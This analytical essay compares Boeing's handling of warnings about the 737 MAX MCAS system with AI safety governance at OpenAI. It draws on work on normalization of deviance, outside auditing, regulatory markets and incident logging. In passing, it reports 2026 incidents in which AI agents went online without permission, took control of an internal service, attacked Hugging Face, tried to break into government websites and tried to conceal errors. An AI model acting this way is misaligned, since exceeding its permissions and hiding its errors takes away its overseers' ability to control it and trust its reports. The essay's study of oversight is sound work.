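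| No rule determined what a doubt could stop | Pierson's warning; the 2025 update; the 2026 emails | GPT-4o's 2024 launch | The MCAS hazard rating; OpenAI's security alerts since August 2026 |

A fixed release date does not fully explain these cases. GPT-4o's 2024 launch had a fixed date and a shortened test period, but nobody has shown that the tests missed a danger. The 2025 update had no known deadline, and OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. Boeing's most damaging commitment was its promise that pilots would not need simulator training, which was a target rather than a date. A company can delay a release by a week, but Boeing could not have partly broken that promise.

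It seems to matter who judges a warning. In most of the cases that ended badly, that person also wanted the product to go ahead. This doesn't prove bias, because the same people usually knew the most about the product. At the June 2016 meeting, the engineers shared both a schedule and a belief about how pilots react, and the notes don't show how much each affected their judgment. This matters for the remedy, because someone from outside the program would be free of the schedule but might well hold the same belief.

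The companies differ most in how high employees' warnings reached. At Boeing, doubts about MCAS mostly stayed among specialists, although the evidence that the program's leaders never heard them is largely those leaders' own testimony, which serves their interests. Better escalation might have helped at Boeing, but OpenAI employees had already sent the 2026 emails straight to top executives.

Companies paid the evaluators in nearly every case, including those that turned out well, so that pay can't explain why only some decisions went wrong. The clearest documented harm is a Boeing employee pressing a colleague to sign off on a noncompliant airplane. Nobody has documented an outside AI evaluator softening a finding to keep a client, but outsiders would struggle to detect this when the company can veto what the evaluator publishes.

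The most consistent problem at both companies is the lack of a rule about what an employee's concern can stop. MCAS is a partial exception, since a catastrophic rating would have forced Boeing to change the design, but the engineers who wanted the design also chose the rating. OpenAI likewise decides for itself whether a model has crossed its Critical threshold. Such a rule does little unless someone with no stake in the launch decides when it applies.

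### Normalization of deviance

Most writers who compare MCAS with AI focus on the software. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) treats MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a failure of redundancy and concludes that people must be able to override an automated system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a safety decision must never rest on "one unvalidated feed". This lesson applies well to the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because users' approval shaped both its training and the decision to release it.

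The parallel between the organizations has had less attention. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, made a short version of the argument in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (July 2024), saying that executives aren't evil, but a looming launch date tempts them into shortcuts, which then become habits. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed version. It compares AI companies with the organizations behind the 737 MAX crashes, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

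Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because no accident has yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the Challenger case. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. By the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe. This did not require recklessness, since the managers and engineers who authorized the launch sincerely believed it was safe.

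Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from this literature and look for each in AI development:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like friction. They see it in the competition among the leading AI companies and between the United States and China.
- **False assurance from success** means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no known harm, people take this as a sign that both the model and the tests are good.
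- **Structural secrecy** means that an organization's ordinary divisions keep information from the people who need it, without anyone hiding it. Safety teams, product teams and leaders at AI companies work in separate circles.
- **Eroded oversight** means that the overseer comes to depend on, and trust, the company it oversees. AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety frameworks.

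The four mechanisms do describe conditions at AI companies, but MCAS is an awkward example of normalization. Normalization requires repeated departures from a standard without incident, whereas Boeing's engineers were judging a new system that met the standard as they read it. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them. This is hard to reconcile with their own point that normalization needs no villains, and with the emails, in which most of the engineers seem to have believed the reassuring answers. False assurance fits better, since Boeing was reassured by the safe record of the older speed trim system.

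Boeing's factory is a better example of normalization. Workers struggled for years with the procedure for removing parts, and reminders seemed an adequate response until a door plug came off in flight. The closest match at OpenAI is the six weeks between late May 2026, when an internal team saw agents going online without permission, and the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing terrible happened at first, and the activity continued. But if the leaders of incident response really had not understood what the team had found, this was structural secrecy more than normalization, because no one with authority had accepted the activity.

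The July attack ended OpenAI's run of apparent success, so the risk of false assurance may now come from getting used to incidents. OpenAI has had more than ten, including attempts to break into US government websites and to conceal errors, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. If each one ends without serious injury, the next may alarm people less. But OpenAI has disclosed such incidents and tightened its rules after them, which is the opposite of normalizing them.

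Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from normalizing risk. If a company is learning, its safety rules should change in response to new safety information, and generally get stricter, whereas if it is normalizing risk, they should loosen when competitors act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts, adopted after the attack, looks like learning. Anthropic's decision to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry could be either candor or loosening. Two changes are too few to show a trend, and nobody seems to have yet coded the full revision histories, as the researchers propose.

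Their remedies follow from the four mechanisms. A company's safety staff should be able to halt a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for shipping it. Before a launch, the staff should imagine that it has failed and write down a plausible chain of decisions that led to the failure. A company that releases a model in stages should move to the next stage only if it has positive evidence of safety, not merely because no one has proved harm. The proposal most relevant to warnings is that the company should record each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it, with a deadline, to someone outside the line of managers.

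The last step matters most. A written reply to the Boeing engineer's question about the single sensor would probably have stated that one sensor met the standard for the hazard rating. That was correct but wouldn't have helped, because someone outside the program would have had to ask whether the rating was right. The researchers warn that new rules alone won't suffice, since normalization happens while people follow the rules. But most of their remedies are rules, and a company could turn written replies or exercises in imagining failure into routine paperwork.

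### Independent auditors and private regulators

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use Boeing to argue that AI companies should not check their own work. They want outside auditors with deep access to confidential material, including training records, board minutes and interviews with staff. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to one where auditors know enough to rule out serious deception.

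Their account of the MAX simplifies the record slightly. They write that Boeing certified 96 percent of the airplane's parts itself, which is more than the 79 of 91 certification tasks that the House committee counted. They quote the 2016 survey's 39 percent without the word "potential". They write that managers putting the schedule first often overruled the experts who raised concerns. That fairly describes the rudder cable dispute, but not the emails about MCAS, which fellow engineers answered.

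The assumption that pilots react in four seconds came from FAA guidance, so an auditor independent of Boeing who checked MCAS against the applicable standard would have found that it complied and might have passed it. Brundage and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by insisting that auditors choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. An auditor who also read the coordination sheets and found the ten-second result might have asked why Boeing had set it aside.

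Their best idea for these cases is that each audit finding should state its assumptions and lapse when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, any finding on the original MCAS would have lapsed on March 30, 2016, when Boeing approved the stronger version. Similarly, a test of one checkpoint would not automatically cover the later checkpoint that a company released.

The group acknowledges that the two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible and that even aviation's long-established system leaves some risk. The proposal mainly covers models whose developers do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An audit also needs a standard to audit against, and it can inform a launch decision but does not make it. Some of the authors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models for AI companies, so they know the work well and would also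 gain from more of it.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, would go further and make the outside body a regulator. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license private firms to achieve them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one of those firms. A firm that let its clients miss the outcomes could lose its license. This is stronger than the White House accord, under which companies hire their own auditors and no government licenses those auditors.

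*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives an example about biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every developer of an advanced model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm. A panel of experts would license firms whose methods gave high confidence that a model would not help terrorist groups or other non-state actors make certain toxins. The panel would keep revising what counted as high confidence as attacks improved. The public authority would decide how safe models must be, and the firms would compete to find cheaper or better ways to test for that.

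Clark and Hadfield use Boeing as one of their cautionary examples. They cite a 2015 finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing work on the agency's behalf, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. They imagine that a manufacturer had instead spun off its safety staff as an independent firm under FAA supervision. The firm's managers would not have been responsible for delivering airplanes.

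Less reassuringly, they require this imaginary firm to guarantee that new airplanes are safe and that typical pilots can learn to fly them "within a day of study". Boeing's limit was 16 hours, so the firm would have an even tighter training target than the one that distorted Boeing's judgement, and its own reason to hope that pilots did not need a simulator. Independence from the manufacturer doesn't help much if the government writes the manufacturer's commercial aim into the firm's mandate.

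Hadfield and Clark admit that their scheme depends on governments being willing to pay for oversight and to revoke licenses. The private regulators might go easy on their clients to please them, as credit rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Competition among regulators could also fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI, because they would be too few to support several regulators. The market for the most advanced models is already close to that. If one regulator oversaw most of those models, a government would struggle to revoke that regulator's license.

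### Standards, recalls and faults

The biggest difference between the two industries is that aviation had a certification standard. A Boeing engineer who doubted MCAS could rate a failure on the same scale the FAA used, from minor to catastrophic. An AI employee usually has only the company's own framework, which may be vague about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 25 percent for how well it explains its governance, because its framework describes a process of planning, evaluating and deciding but gives too little detail about which bodies take part.

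Responsibility for safety decisions can also change quickly. OpenAI has broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved the work on biological and hacking dangers into the teams that build its systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Many security organizations consider it an improvement to have assessors close to the engineering, but the change also puts them in a position like that of Boeing's authorized representatives, who worked among colleagues with a product to finish. The Next Web points out that a named team used to decide whether a model had reached a critical threshold, so outsiders and staff knew whom to hold responsible.

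A standard can also work against an employee who raises a concern. Boeing could set aside its engineers' questions partly because the design met the rules. An AI company has no government certificate to cite, so it may find it harder to dismiss concerns that way. On balance, the lack of a standard still hurts AI employees more than it helps them, because a standard brings a regulator that can refuse approval, even if the FAA seldom used that power against Boeing.

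An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it much faster than an airline can modify a fleet. But if the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and nobody can recall every copy the way regulators grounded every MAX in the world within days of the second crash. Answering doubts before release is therefore even more important for published weights than for an airplane.

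AI faults are also harder to define. Investigators could inspect a shuttle seal or replay the sensor data from a MAX, as Barkett and colleagues acknowledge, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a fault at all. Experts disagreed about the 2026 incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that the AI safety community largely saw a crisis of alignment, meaning that the models' aims were wrong, and they offer a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. The diagnosis affects whether a company should retrain the model or secure its servers.

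The difference in how clearly failures can be identified is easy to exaggerate. Aviation experts still disagree about why the Ethiopian Airlines sensor failed. In AI, "the model feels slightly off" is a vague complaint, but "an agent reached the internet without permission" is as definite as a broken vane. As companies give models more tools, more of the models' failures will be definite, and managers will have less excuse for treating warnings as subjective.

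### Staff who can leave

AI researchers are probably in a stronger position to raise concerns than Boeing's engineers were. Some of Boeing's engineers told Ewbank that they feared for their jobs, whereas both proposals for outside oversight assume that governments struggle to hire people with AI researchers' skills, which suggests that a researcher who quits can easily find other work. AI staff have also published open letters, resigned in public and, according to Mills, debated with colleagues whether their companies should train new models at all.

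AI companies claim a safety mission. Barkett and colleagues count this as a limit on their analogy, because these companies know far more about the risks of their products than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and have large teams working on those risks. An employee who raises a safety concern at such a company can appeal to its stated purpose, which may be one reason OpenAI's researchers were able to stop GPT-6.1 Astra.

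The evidence that these advantages change decisions is mixed, however. Business Standard's reprint of the Times report describes the executives' answer to the 2026 emails as part of a pattern in which the company did not prioritize security, despite its mission. Barkett and colleagues note that safety commentary is, for some developers, "part of the commercial identity". A public commitment to safety can lead a company to listen to employees' warnings, but it can also make its leaders too confident that they already do.

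Resigning also gives employees little power. Although it may alert the public, it removes the person most likely to keep asking questions. Pierson's request for a study of defects seems to have lapsed after he retired. Experts are scarce, which protects AI staff but also leaves regulators and auditors short of people who could check what the staff report.

### Warnings that nobody investigates

All we know about the MCAS emails comes from investigations that followed 346 deaths. If the same engineers had asked the same questions and nothing had gone wrong, the emails would not have become public. Investigators of a disaster look for earlier warnings and almost always find some. They rarely look for similar warnings that turned out to be mistaken, or for warnings that a manager acted on in time to prevent an accident.

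It is hard to know how often a company ignores good warnings. Boeing halted MAX flights over suspect engine discs in 2017, and OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, so both companies have listened at times. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August a significant number of OpenAI's research workloads were still paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. There may be many quieter examples at both companies. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because they were well documented, and concede that the cases can't show how often such conditions end in failure.

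Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, adds to the problem. The engineer's email about a pilot who took ten seconds to react now looks like a prediction of the crashes, but in 2012 it described one simulator result among many. A fair test is whether the answer was reasonable given what the person answering knew, or could easily have checked, at the time.

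Some of the criticism depends less on hindsight than the rest. The 2012 hazard rating was defensible, though less so after Boeing made MCAS stronger. The June 2016 claim that MCAS would shut down if a sensor was faulty was wrong when it was made, and the engineers realized this within a week. At OpenAI, the on-call staff had a plausible explanation for the June 27 alert, but by July 7, when the company restarted its hacking tests, it knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. The executives' reply to the emails can be criticized without hindsight because it did not address the concern.

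OpenAI and two independent research organizations published separate reports on the attack on August 26, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Within six weeks, the attack had received more outside scrutiny than most corporate failures get, but that scrutiny was brief. The investigators had planned two days on OpenAI's premises, and the company invited them back twice to look at more data, according to METR's report, quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. By contrast, the House inquiry into the MAX lasted 18 months and could compel Boeing to hand over records.

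The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly violates its developer's or user's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Logging and investigating them would produce evidence before a disaster, much as aviation learns from near misses. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar system, modeled on aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting. They add that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to reconstruct what happened or recover from it, so companies can't count on learning from one.

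Neither proposal would capture warnings that companies heeded unless the companies also logged concerns that led to no incident and how they responded. Boeing or OpenAI could start doing this now. After a few years, each could compare the concerns it dismissed with the faults that later appeared to see how good its judgement was.

### A thousand concerns in one week

Such a log would also have to handle a large number of concerns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company's staff and testers raise 1,000 concerns about a new model, ten of them serious. The company screens them using a small team or another model, which catches 90 percent of the serious concerns and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others.

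| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 198 | 207 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 792 | 793 |
| All concerns | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 207 flagged concerns are serious, or about one in 23, because there are far more harmless concerns than serious ones and the screen flags a fifth of the harmless ones. If each flagged concern takes one reviewer a day, ten reviewers need about 21 working days. The company has allowed one week for testing, which is enough time to review 50 concerns. If the reviewers take the flagged concerns in random order, they can expect to find about two of the ten serious ones before the launch.

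The company could expand to 42 reviewers to finish in time, delay the launch by about three weeks, or make the screen stricter. If the screen wrongly flagged only 4 percent of the harmless concerns and still caught nine serious ones, it would flag about 49 in total, which ten reviewers could handle in the week. But a stricter screen usually misses more of the serious concerns.

Grouping the concerns might be the easiest improvement. Many people will report the same fault in different words, and if the 207 flagged concerns described only 40 separate problems, ten reviewers could examine them in four days. Boeing had 35 Speak Up reports about one procedure, and investigators seem to have closed most of them one at a time. Reviewers could also start with the concerns that would be most serious if true, so that any they don't reach matter less.

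In some cases this arithmetic is a fair defense for managers. A company can miss a serious warning without anyone being lazy or dishonest, and a critic who later finds that one email will not see the 198 false alarms around it. Alerts can also go unanswered in other industries. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty software update, after nobody acted on 97 automated alerts that came before the market opened.

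That is a poor defense of the decisions at Boeing and OpenAI, however, because somebody read each of the MCAS questions, Pierson's letters and the 2026 emails, and most got an answer. The problem was the quality of the answers.

The number of alerts could become a bigger problem as companies rely on automatic monitoring. If the system behind OpenAI's 30-minute rule had the same error rates as the invented screen, and real breaches were just as rare, the team on call would get 22 false alarms for every real one. After enough false alarms, the team would be tempted to assume the next one was false too.
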